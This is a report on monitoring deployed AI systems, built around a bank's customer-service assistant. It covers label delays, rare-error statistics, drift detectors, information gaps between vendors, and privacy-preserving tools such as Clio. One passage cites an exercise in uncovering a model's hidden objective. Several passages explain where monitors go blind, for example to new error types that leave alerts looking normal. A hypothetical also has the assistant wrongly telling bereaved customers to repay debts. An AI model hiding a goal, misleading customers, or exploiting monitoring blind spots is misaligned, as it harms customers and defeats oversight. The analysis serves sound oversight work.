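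Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. Lafrance and colleagues simulated how such a delay affects an alarm that goes off when precision falls by more than five percentage points, assuming 300 new cases a day. With instant labels, the alarm first went off about ten days into the simulated drift. With labels a week late, it went off about a week later. With labels a month late, it never went off, but the simulation lasted only about five weeks. By the end, labels had arrived only for the first few days, before precision had fallen much, so the experiment doesn't show that such a monitor would never detect the problem.

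Their alternative is to look for weak points before release by building a causal model of the data, weakening one relation at a time, and recording how much weakening the classifier can tolerate. In the treatment example, the limit was a weakening of roughly 35%, with an interval from 21% to 44%. This method needs no labels from live use, but it depends on someone having thought of the right relation to weaken and on the causal model being approximately correct.

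Delayed labels are easier to handle than a biased selection of labels. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the outcome, the performance estimate is merely out of date. If which labels arrive does depend on the model or the outcome, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer won't fix it.

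The bank could easily create this bias by having employees read only the conversations that a monitor flags. They would never see an error that the monitor missed, so the monitor would appear to have perfect sensitivity. Complaints are skewed too, since customers rarely report errors in their favour.

A system can even make its own labels misleading by helping to prevent the outcomes it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive medicine. If the medicine works, the patient stays healthy and the prediction looks wrong, so the more infections the system helps prevent, the less accurate it appears. The same would happen at the bank if its assistant warned a customer about a suspicious transfer and the customer cancelled it. One remedy is to withhold the system's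 output from randomly chosen people and measure its accuracy on them, but once doctors rely on the system, this may put those patients at risk.

Organisations can also use substitute labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how Coombs and colleagues use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compare them with an imaging system's predictions. Staff review the disagreements. This is fast, but such labels need the same checking as an LLM judge's verdicts. Another approach is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. Solozobov warns that this typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, an assistant that still has the old dispute deadline in its documents would probably be just as confident as it was before the deadline changed.

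Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as a series of formal statistical tests. The first tests check for a change in the data. If they find one, a further test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance, and a last step looks for the groups most affected. The tolerance is sensible because tests on a large system will detect many changes that don't matter. If the bank compares two days of about 33,000 conversations each, a rise from 10% to 11% in the share about mortgages is more than four standard errors, which would be significant on any ordinary test.

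The proposal has gaps, most of which Dolin and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests for concept drift and performance require labels, and they list the shortage of labels as an open problem at each stage. They cover only predictive models and leave language models to future work. They also order the tests on the assumption that problems start in the data. If a vendor made the assistant worse by rewriting its instructions, the questions and the right answers would stay the same, so the later tests might never run. Dolin and colleagues make a stronger case for the need for monitoring than for their method. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

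### One serious error in 10,000

Suppose now that labels arrive instantly and are always right. Rare errors would still be hard to monitor.

Let a serious error be one that could cost a customer a lot of money, and suppose that the assistant makes one in every 10,000 conversations. That is 100 a month. The bank buys an excellent monitor with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. Of the 100 serious errors, it flags 95. Of the 999,900 other conversations, it wrongly flags 1%, which is 9,999. The share of alerts that are real is

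**true alerts / all alerts = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%**

Good conversations outnumber bad ones so heavily that if a monitor wrongly flags even 1% of the good ones, more than 99 in 100 of its alerts are false. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.99%.

A second, equally good monitor could recheck the flagged conversations. If the two monitors made mistakes independently, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. But if they tended to make the same mistakes, as LLM judges may, the second would remove far fewer of the false alerts.

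The number of alerts is also nearly useless for tracking changes in serious errors. If these errors doubled to 200 a month, the total would rise from 10,094 to about 10,188, but chance alone would move it by about 100 in a typical month. A fall in specificity from 99% to 98.99% would add about as many alerts as the doubling.

The monitor is still a good way to find cases to repair, if the bank has enough staff to read the alerts. An employee who reads all 10,094 alerts will find 95 serious errors, compared with about one in the same number of random conversations. But the monitor is a poor basis for any automatic response, such as ending every flagged conversation, which would cut off about 10,000 customers to protect 95.

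### How many conversations the bank must read

The bank might prefer a random audit because it avoids the monitor's biases, but a random audit can miss rare errors. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious error, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of containing none. A careless reader of such an audit could report that the assistant makes no serious errors.

A larger audit with no serious errors would support a stronger claim. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the bank would need to review about 30,000 conversations without finding a serious error. An assistant with that rate would pass such an audit only about 5% of the time, and one with half that rate would pass only about 22% of the time. In general, *n* reviews without a serious error rule out a rate above about 3/*n* at this confidence level.

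Detecting a change is harder still. Suppose that the bank wants to notice if the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, tests only for an increase, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. For rare events, the number of labelled conversations it needs in each period is approximately

**n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²**

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the error rates before and after, and the two constants come from the 5% and 80% targets. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, *n* is about 185,000. The bank would have to label 185,000 conversations from before the change and another 185,000 from after it. For comparison, noticing that ordinary bad answers had doubled from 4% to 8% takes about 430 in each period. A monitoring programme can therefore work well for everyday mistakes and still be almost blind to the serious ones.

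The bank could detect a doubling of serious errors with less work by reviewing alerts. The doubling would raise the share of flagged conversations that contain a serious error from 0.94% to about 1.87%, and the bank could detect that change by reading roughly 2,000 alerts in each period. But this works only if the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the additional errors are of a kind it catches. If a new model started to make a mistake that the monitor couldn't detect, the alerts would look normal.

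Employees can estimate how many errors the monitor misses by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Suppose they read all 10,094 alerts and find the 95 real errors among them, then read 30,000 random unflagged conversations and find no errors. After reading about 40,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged conversations is below 1 in 10,000. But there are about 990,000 unflagged conversations, so the monitor could still have missed up to 99 errors, and the monthly total could be anywhere from 95 to about 194.

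The claimed sensitivity of 95% is equally hard to check. If the vendor tested the monitor on 20 known serious errors and it caught 19, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 75%. The bank would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen conversations to find another 20 errors. It could test the monitor on artificial errors instead, but the monitor might catch those more or less often than real ones.

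*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that helps when human labels are scarce by combining a few of them with many machine predictions. At the bank, a program would average the judge's verdicts on all one million conversations, then correct that average by the average difference between verdict and label in a random sample graded by people. This would give a valid confidence interval that is narrower than one from the human labels alone.

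How much narrower the interval gets depends on how closely the machine's verdicts match the human labels. In the example where 4% of answers were bad and the judge had 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the best weighting would save the bank about 29% of its labels. For serious errors at 1 in 10,000, the monitor with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would save less than 1%, because nearly all of its alerts would be false. Random sampling limits the savings here, and the bank would gain much more by using a large share of its labels on flagged conversations.

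### Testing many things every day

So far the bank has run one test at a time, but in practice a monitoring dashboard runs many tests every day, and each can raise a false alarm.

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Suppose a dashboard tests 14 measures every day, such as the length of questions, the mix of topics and the share of customers who give up. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.95 to the power of 14, or 49%, so there will be at least one on 51% of days when nothing has changed. Real measures tend to move together, which usually lowers the 51%, but an employee who sees a false alarm every second day will soon start ignoring the alarms.

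The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 14 tests then uses a threshold of 0.05/14, or about 0.36%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls to just under 5%.

The correction makes each test less sensitive. A test that would catch a given change 80% of the time at the 5% level catches it only about 42% of the time at the stricter level. To get back to 80%, the bank would need about twice as much data. The correction also covers only one day, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is still about 78%. If the bank corrects for all 420 tests in the month, it will catch the same change on a given day only about 12% of the time. If it plans to monitor indefinitely, it has no final number of tests to divide by.

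Some drift measures have no false-alarm rate. Solozobov describes the Population Stability Index (PSI) as the most common monitoring metric in financial services, so the bank may well use it already. To calculate it, software sorts a reference set into bins, often ten of equal size, and sorts the new data into the same bins. For each bin, it multiplies the difference between the new and reference shares by the natural logarithm of their ratio, then adds up the results. Identical distributions give zero. By convention, a value above 0.2 indicates a significant shift, whatever the sample size.

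Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested this convention on a public dataset of people's incomes with 14 input columns. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors compared a fresh random batch with the data it came from, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated the experiment five times and averaged the results.

| Samples per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
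| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

The math predicts this pattern. With ten bins and no real change, the expected PSI of one column is roughly nine divided by the batch size. At 50 samples that is 0.18, which is close to the threshold. With 14 columns, at least one is almost certain to cross it. At 200 samples, the expected value is about 0.045.

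The bank has some 33,000 conversations a day, but if it monitors small groups separately, as is good practice, it could have only 50 a day about, say, mortgages in Spanish. The standard threshold would then produce an alarm almost daily for that group. For groups this small, the bank should pool several weeks of data or set a higher threshold.

Singh's paper is a small, single-author preprint based on one dataset, and it contains inconsistencies and an arithmetic error. According to the text, the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for three other detectors, but the tables show identical false-alarm counts with and without it. The paper also gives 0.05/14 as about 0.007, twice the correct value. One of the three detectors, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares a single column at a time. Fourteen such tests at the 5% level should give false alarms on about 15 days in 30,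 yet the "uncorrected" version averaged 0.4 or fewer. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both runs. The PSI results don't depend on this and agree with the theory, so they are more trustworthy than the paper's advice on corrections.

A low false-alarm count alone doesn't show that a detector works well, either. Another of Singh's detectors, maximum mean discrepancy with its default settings, hardly ever gave a false alarm, but it also missed almost all of the drift that Singh deliberately introduced.

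### Tests that allow constant checking

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as change-point detection, an older field of statistics. A monitor checks a stream of results and raises an alarm when they appear to have changed. Its designer tries to keep false alarms rare and detect real changes quickly. Ordinary tests suit this task poorly because they require a sample size fixed in advance. A bank that runs one test every day for a year at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms.

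An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts and however often people check the results. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents one such test, PITMonitor, which checks whether a model's probability forecasts are still as well calibrated as before. It works roughly like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed.

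1. When the outcome of a forecast becomes known, the monitor records where it fell within the range that the model had predicted, for example at the 90th percentile.
2. It ranks this value among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Before seeing each new rank, it places a bet at fair odds, guided by where recent values have tended to fall.
4. It multiplies the winnings together. If nothing has changed, the bets have no expected profit, and by a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%.
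5. It raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value.

A change could begin at any time, so to keep its guarantee the monitor spreads its stake over all possible starting times. Later starting times get a smaller share and therefore need stronger evidence.

Farran tested PITMonitor on an artificial benchmark of 10,000 data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The change happened suddenly, happened gradually, or began in some of the inputs and then spread. The table compares PITMonitor with ADWIN, an established detector that adjusts how far back it looks.

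| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with a false alarm before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Streams with a correct detection (same for all three changes) | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Average delay after a sudden change, in observations | 77 | 27 |
| Average delay after a gradual change | 189 | 27 |
| Average delay after a spreading local change | 1,919 | 115 |

The first two rows add up to 100% for each detector, so every failure was an early false alarm and neither detector missed a change completely. ADWIN did better on every measure. Farran argues for PITMonitor because of its guarantee. ADWIN limits false alarms only within a single window, so its chance of a false alarm can grow as the stream gets longer. This argument is sound, but 2,500 stable observations are too few to show how much it matters. Four of the other detectors, all on default settings, gave false alarms in about 90%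 of streams or more, so it seems unwise to use a detector from a software library without tuning it.

The guarantee assumes that the results are statistically stable until the change, and weekly or seasonal patterns at a real bank would break that assumption. PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, and it reacts more slowly after a long stable period.

PITMonitor also needs outcomes, so any delay in the labels adds to the delays in the table. It would not fit the bank's assistant directly, because the assistant writes text and doesn't make numerical forecasts, but the bank could use the same betting method on a stream of audited conversations marked right or wrong. This could work well for everyday mistakes, since a few hundred audited conversations contain plenty of evidence about a 4% error rate. The method still couldn't track serious errors, because the bank would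 expect to find only about 0.2 of them in 1,919 randomly chosen conversations, or 0.4 if the rate had doubled.

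## Who can see what along the value chain

The previous section assumed that the bank could read any conversation it wanted to check. Often it can't, because the vendor keeps the transcripts. The host keeps the record of which model answered, and the developer keeps the test results that might explain a fault. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops described this as "information asymmetry in monitoring". Each party can therefore answer some questions about the system but not others.

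Information asymmetry takes three forms. A party may lack the data, either because nobody recorded it or because another company did. It may have the data but not be free to share it. Or it may be free to share the data but not know who needs it. Each form needs a different remedy. Better logging won't change a contract that forbids sharing, and permission to share won't help a developer who doesn't know that a bank depends on how its model reads tables.

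All three forms appear in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 study by Pratt and Tanjaya for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The study found that developers may lack data about how people use their models, while application builders generate such data but may be unable to share it. Activity logs can contain personal data, and a promise of confidentiality to a business customer may cover even what the customer uses the model for. Sometimes the only obstacle is a missing contract clause. For example, a host might be well placed to gather feedback on a model but have no agreement with its customers that allows it. Privacy and antitrust concerns can restrict sharing even within one company.

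Pratt and Tanjaya also describe "finger-pointing", where nobody has agreed who should collect or report what, and each organisation blames the others. Their evidence came from six working-group sessions, a workshop and a review of public documents, so it has much the same limits as NIST's.

### One wrong answer, five partial views

The table shows what each party would typically see at the bank. The details depend on the contracts, and a company with several roles sees more. OpenAI, for example, is the developer, host and application builder of ChatGPT.

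| Party | Usually sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, its own test results, planned changes to the model | The bank's conversations, unless it also hosts the model |
| Host | Number of requests, response times, which copy of the model answered; the text also passes through its machines, but it may have promised not to read it | The customer's account, the bank's current fees |
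| Application builder (the vendor) | The assistant's instructions, the documents it retrieved, the conversations | How the developer trained and tested the model, what the customer did next |
| Deployer (the bank) | The correct fees, the customer's account, complaints, and transcripts if the vendor supplies them | The retrieved documents, which copy of the model answered |
| User (the customer) | Her question, the answer and its consequences | Everything behind the chat window, and other customers' conversations |

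Suppose a customer asks the assistant whether she can withdraw cash abroad for free. It answers yes, but only premium accounts have that benefit and hers is a standard account. The bank charges her $12, and she complains.

The bank can see from the customer's account that the answer was wrong, but the transcript doesn't show why, so the bank asks the vendor. The vendor's logs show that the assistant found the right page of the fee schedule, which has a table covering two types of account, and passed it to the model. The model apparently read the wrong row. The vendor changed nothing that week, so it asks the host. Four days earlier, the host had switched to a quantized copy of the model, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and is cheaper to run. The developer has test results showing that quantized copies misread tables more often, but it has never seen the bank's fee schedule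 and doesn't know that anyone uses the model this way.

No single party can explain the error. The bank doesn't have the record of which copy answered. The vendor has the conversation but may not be free to send the account details in it to the host or the developer. The developer could publish its test results but doesn't know that the vendor needs them.

Even if they pooled all their records, the quantized copy would only be the most likely cause of the error, because a language model can also misread a table by chance. To check, the vendor could give the same question and page to the old and quantized copies a few hundred times each and compare their error rates, but the host may no longer offer the old copy.

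Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, also conclude that, for AI in general, even developers, hosts and application providers have only partial information. Rao and colleagues quote this remark but credit it to Srikumar and colleagues. They make the same mistake with the remark, mentioned earlier, that the effectiveness of monitoring measures varies between sectors. In Stein and Dunlop's article, that remark is about how well monitoring has worked in fields such as health care and transport, so it gives less support than it seemed to for the claim that each use of AI needs its own monitoring.

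Even skilled investigators can fail when they lack one piece of information. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise, described by Shah and colleagues, in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. The exercise was staged, and most faults at a bank would be less well hidden, but the bank and its vendor would normally lack access to the training data too.

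### What developers tell the public

Some of these gaps would matter less if developers published more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much they publish. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications, on 100 one-point indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects afterwards. One of the points is for disclosing the quantization of the model that customers get through the developer's main distribution channels, which is what the bank's vendor needed to know.

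The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public information. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, and final scores were about 10 points higher on average than the initial ones.

The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Companies did fairly well on publishing rules for users, averaging 69% on acceptable-use policies, but badly on disclosing what happened once people had the model. They averaged 25% on usage data and 29% on impact, a group of indicators about which products, companies and governments use the model. Six of the 13 companies scored zero on usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on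 how much people used its flagship model.

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored at least 80% on both groups, but a high score doesn't always mean that the public learned how people use a model. Under a rule new to this edition, a developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party it depends on to get it. IBM and Writer both disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what, so they may have earned some of their usage points this way. Such a disclosure is still useful to a deployer, because it shows that the developer isn't watching how customers use the model.

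The index measures only what the public can learn. Google scored zero on usage data but presumably knows a great deal about how people use Gemini. Developers may also share information with business customers in confidence. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the public can't see much, but weaker evidence about what a vendor could find out by asking.

The average in the 2024 edition was 58, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse. The two averages are hard to compare, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14. Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

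Pratt and Tanjaya examined which monitoring and reporting practices 12 model providers had adopted as of November 2024. Between four and six monitored for incidents and policy violations. At most three published usage statistics by region, industry or purpose. None had tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders, and none systematically reported AI incidents to a third party. Providers that monitored how people used their models mostly kept the findings private. The study recorded only whether a practice existed, so weak and strong versions counted the same.

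A follow-up, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 organisations and finds "significant" progress among the leading ones in sharing usage information. Its summary page rates the others "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. It concludes that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) again names Pratt and Tanjaya as the authors, so the follow-up is not an independent check on the earlier work.

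### Linking the records

Even if each company disclosed more, the information would still be scattered among different sources. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments help connect it. They distinguish three kinds of information. Integration information covers which applications and industries use a model, and hosts usually have it. Usage information covers what people do with an application, and application builders usually have it. Impact information covers harms and wider effects, and much of it has to come from incident reports and the people affected.

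Under the proposal, governments would ask each party for a few figures. Hosts might report usage by industry and region, and minutes of downtime per month. Application builders might report what people use a system for and how much it uses tools such as a web browser. Analysts would then combine these figures with incident reports to choose a response, such as a new safeguard.

Linking complaints to hosts' usage figures lets a regulator compare complaint rates as well as counts. Suppose a regulator receives 300 complaints about bad loan advice from assistants built on model A and 100 about assistants built on model B. With only these counts, it would probably investigate model A first. But if hosts report 30 million banking conversations on model A and 2 million on model B, the rates are 10 and 50 complaints per million, so model B's rate is five times as high. The regulator would still have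 to ask whether model B's customers have harder questions or complain more readily.

Stein and colleagues point to precedents. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the US Food and Drug Administration links what individual doctors observe to a drug's effects across the population. Transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. These examples show that governments can run such systems, but not that one would work for AI. The proposal is a short position paper and doesn't test one.

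Linking records also depends on shared labels. If a customer complains only about "the bank's chatbot", nobody can match the complaint to the usage figures for a particular model. The regulator might learn from totals that complaints rose the week the host changed its copy of the model, but to explain an individual error, someone would still have to trace the customer's answer through the vendor's logs.

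### Whether the developer should do the monitoring

An obvious alternative is to give the job to the party with the best view. The argument runs as follows.

1. The party that sees the most of a system's behaviour is best placed to find its faults.
2. The developer sees the most.
3. The party best placed to find faults should be responsible for looking for them.
4. Therefore the developer should be responsible for monitoring.

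When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability, it received arguments for focusing on developers and for focusing on deployers. According to NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the argument for developers is that they make the critical early decisions and have "privileged knowledge" about their models, while the argument for deployers is that an AI system's effects depend on where and how someone uses it. One commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted regulators to focus on those who operate the systems.

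A developer that also hosts its model can see far more conversations than any one bank, which matters most for rare errors. If 100 similar banks used the same model and pooled their samples, each would need to label only about 1,850 conversations in each period to detect a doubling of serious errors, instead of the 185,000 that one bank needs alone. But the developer can't label the conversations itself, because it doesn't know each bank's fees or each customer's account, and so can't tell which answers were right, as the banks can.

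The third premise is also too simple. Finding a fault is only useful if someone can act on it, and the parties can act in different ways. The developer can retrain the model, while the bank can switch off the assistant the same day and refund the customer. Who should have the duty also depends on the parties' incentives and costs, which later sections cover.

The argument does worse in three situations where the developer's view is poor or lacks context.

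**A fine-tuned open-weight model.** Suppose the vendor downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old bank conversations, and runs it on its own machines. The developer sees none of the assistant's conversations. Its published tests cover only the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the assistant behaves. Pratt and Tanjaya say that it is not currently technically feasible for developers of open models to monitor usage logs. The vendor, however, has the logs and controls when the model changes, so it can keep an old copy for comparison. It sees more than it would if it used a model through another company's service, though it may still know little about the original training data.

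Stein and colleagues note that a vendor renting cloud servers still has a large host that could report how much customers use the model, but that when thousands of companies and individuals run copies on private hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, and nobody can easily count the copies. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that developers explore digital signatures or "fingerprints" to help trace their models after release, but Partnership on AI's 2026 follow-up still finds that guidance on reporting the impacts of open models is hard to put into practice. This may partly explain why Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release open-weight models, scored zero on usage data in the transparency index. It doesn't fully excuse Meta, which also runs its own AI services and could publish figures for those.

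**Staff using personal accounts.** A bank employee pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot through a personal account and sends the customer the reply it drafts. The chatbot's developer can see the whole exchange but may not know that the user works for a bank or that a customer will rely on the answer. The bank knows the right answer but doesn't know that the conversation took place. Rao and colleagues report this as an obstacle to monitoring in workplaces, including those that provide approved AI tools, but give no figures on how common it is. The bank can block chatbots on its own computers, but not on an employee's phone. It could learn something by asking staff, without threatening to punish them, what they use and why the approved tool wasn't good enough.

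**An agent working across several companies.** Suppose the bank lets its assistant dispute card payments. To handle one dispute, the assistant checks a courier's tracking service, asks a shop's returns system for a refund, and files a claim with the card network. The courier, the shop and the card network each see only the few requests sent to them. If the customer gets two refunds, each company's records may look normal. The developer of the underlying model may also miss the duplicate, because it doesn't have these companies' records.

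Agent identifiers could help with this. An identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests or outputs so others can tell that they are dealing with an AI agent, which one it is, and perhaps who is responsible for it. In the refund case, each company would store the identifier with the request. An investigator could later collect every record with the same identifier, sort them by time, and see that the agent filed the claim after the shop had agreed to pay.

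How well this works depends partly on the kind of identifier. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the agent's output, and Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that hostile users can easily remove one from text. With credentials, a service can refuse any request that arrives without one. South and colleagues have proposed credentials for agents that extend OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one online service limited access to another. But an agent that logs in with a customer's own password would still look like the customer.

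Identifiers have other limits. They work only if every company records them in a compatible form, and their use is not yet standardised. None of the 12 providers that Pratt and Tanjaya examined had adopted and tracked watermarks or identifiers by November 2024. An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether the action was a mistake. Chan and colleagues also warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help outsiders work out who its user is, even if the identifier contains no name.

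A developer that hosts its model should look for faults that show up across many customers, and deployers should check whether answers are right in their own setting. Each needs information from the other to do this well. NTIA recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers report back on the changes they made and the actual effects.

### What EU law requires the parties to tell each other

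The European Union's AI Act legally requires parts of this exchange. It uses the term "provider" for two of the organisations in the example. The vendor is the provider of the AI system, because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the developer is the provider of the general-purpose AI model.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Give companies that build on the model documentation of its capabilities and limitations |
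| 25 | Supplier of a component for a high-risk system, and the system's provider | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider; report risks to the provider and the authorities |
| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers |

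Together, Articles 26 and 72 create a route for information from the bank back to the vendor. Stein and colleagues describe Article 72 as mandating the reporting of metrics, but it mainly requires the vendor to collect, document and analyse data. It doesn't require the vendor to send regular figures to a regulator, so it wouldn't produce the linked national data that they want. Serious incidents have separate rules, covered in the section on incident reporting.

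The bank's assistant probably falls outside most of these rules. Articles 25, 26 and 72 deal mainly with high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not answering questions about fees. If the bank started using the assistant to assess creditworthiness without the vendor's involvement, the bank would count as the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties. The vendor would then have to cooperate and provide the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Under Article 26, banks can meet their duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

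Article 53 applies whether or not the final system is high-risk, so the vendor should get documentation from the developer. But the article doesn't require the vendor to give the developer any information in return, such as the fact that it relies on the model to read tables. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, even though these developers see the least of how people use their models.

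The duties also start at different times. The obligations on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later, as Wan and colleagues explain. Developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amends the Act, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

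For its current assistant, the bank therefore depends mainly on its contract with the vendor. The cash-withdrawal error suggests that the bank should ask for the documents each answer was based on, a record of which copy of the model produced it, and notice before that copy changes. The vendor can promise the last two only if its own contract with the host provides them.

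## Privacy and security limits on monitoring

Even if the vendor agrees by contract to give the bank every record it has, some records may still be off limits because the bank told its customers that nobody would read their chats, or because the vendor promised to delete them. Rao and colleagues list this problem among the barriers to monitoring. One participant in NIST's workshops described the difficulty of making a system transparent without invading its users' privacy.

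The bank can measure outages and response times without reading any conversations, so monitoring doesn't always conflict with privacy. It does when the evidence of harm is in the text of a conversation, someone has promised not to read or keep that text, and nothing else would reveal the harm. Suppose the assistant tells 12 recently bereaved customers each month that they must repay a dead parent's overdraft from their own money, although the law doesn't require it. They believe the assistant, pay and never complain. The bank's accounts show 12 ordinary payments, so the only evidence of the harm is in the conversations.

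### Limits on collecting, keeping, inspecting and sharing

A law, contract or privacy notice can restrict four different things, and each restriction blocks a different part of monitoring.

| Limit | A typical promise | What the bank can't do | What it might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | "We don't record chats" | Investigate anything afterwards | Count certain events while the chat is running |
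| Keeping | "We delete chats after 30 days" | Check an error that surfaces in week six | Run its checks within the 30 days |
| Inspecting | "Our staff don't read chats" | Have employees grade the answers | Let software grade them |
| Sharing | "We don't pass chats to other companies" | Send a faulty conversation to the developer | Send an invented conversation that causes the same fault |

The substitutes also have weaknesses. If an LLM judge is allowed to read the chats but employees are not, the bank has no human-graded sample from which to estimate the judge's error rates. It is also debatable, depending on the wording of the promise, whether a program that processes a chat has "read" it. Most attempts to reconcile monitoring with privacy assume that it has not.

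### How Clio works

The best-documented attempt is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

1. Software draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A small language model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, phone numbers and other identifying details.
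3. A second program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm (*k*-means) groups answers with similar numbers.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 answers from each remaining group and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a name and a two-sentence description of the group, again without private details.
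6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts browse the result without seeing the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested both the accuracy and the privacy of this process.

| Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the summaries match the conversations? | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% did |
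| Do conversations belong in their groups? | 5,904 assignments in 183 groups | About 97% did |
| Can Clio recover known topics? | 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 ordinary topics | 94% correct |
| Can it recover harmful topics? | 19,488 artificial conversations on 18 topics | 84% correct |
| How much private information remains? | 5,000 real conversations | About 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries, no group descriptions |

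Random guessing would have scored 5% on the ordinary topics, so 94% is a good result. But the researchers gave Clio the correct list of broad topics and asked it only to sort its groups under them. A language model wrote the conversations, nearly 1,000 for each topic, so the test doesn't show how well Clio handles a topic that comes up 12 times. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Clio scored lower on harmful topics partly because Claude is evasive about such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly because the topics overlap.

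People had to read the 200 real conversations to check the summaries. That is a small number, and the reviewers didn't see the accompanying metadata, but the need for this check shows that a company can't fully validate such a system on real data unless someone reads some of that data.

The privacy result is encouraging but less conclusive than a zero suggests. The grader was itself a language model, though it classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The number of groups also matters. When Tamkin and colleagues estimate Clio's running costs, they assume 100 conversations per group. At that size, 5,000 conversations would make about 50 groups, and finding no private information in 50 descriptions rules out only a rate above about 6%. (Their list of experimental runs gives 25,000 conversations for the privacy test, which would lower the limit to about 1.2%.)

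The 1.5% of summaries that still contain private information matter if a company keeps the individual summaries. At the bank, a million conversations a month would produce about 15,000 such summaries.

### What a minimum group size hides

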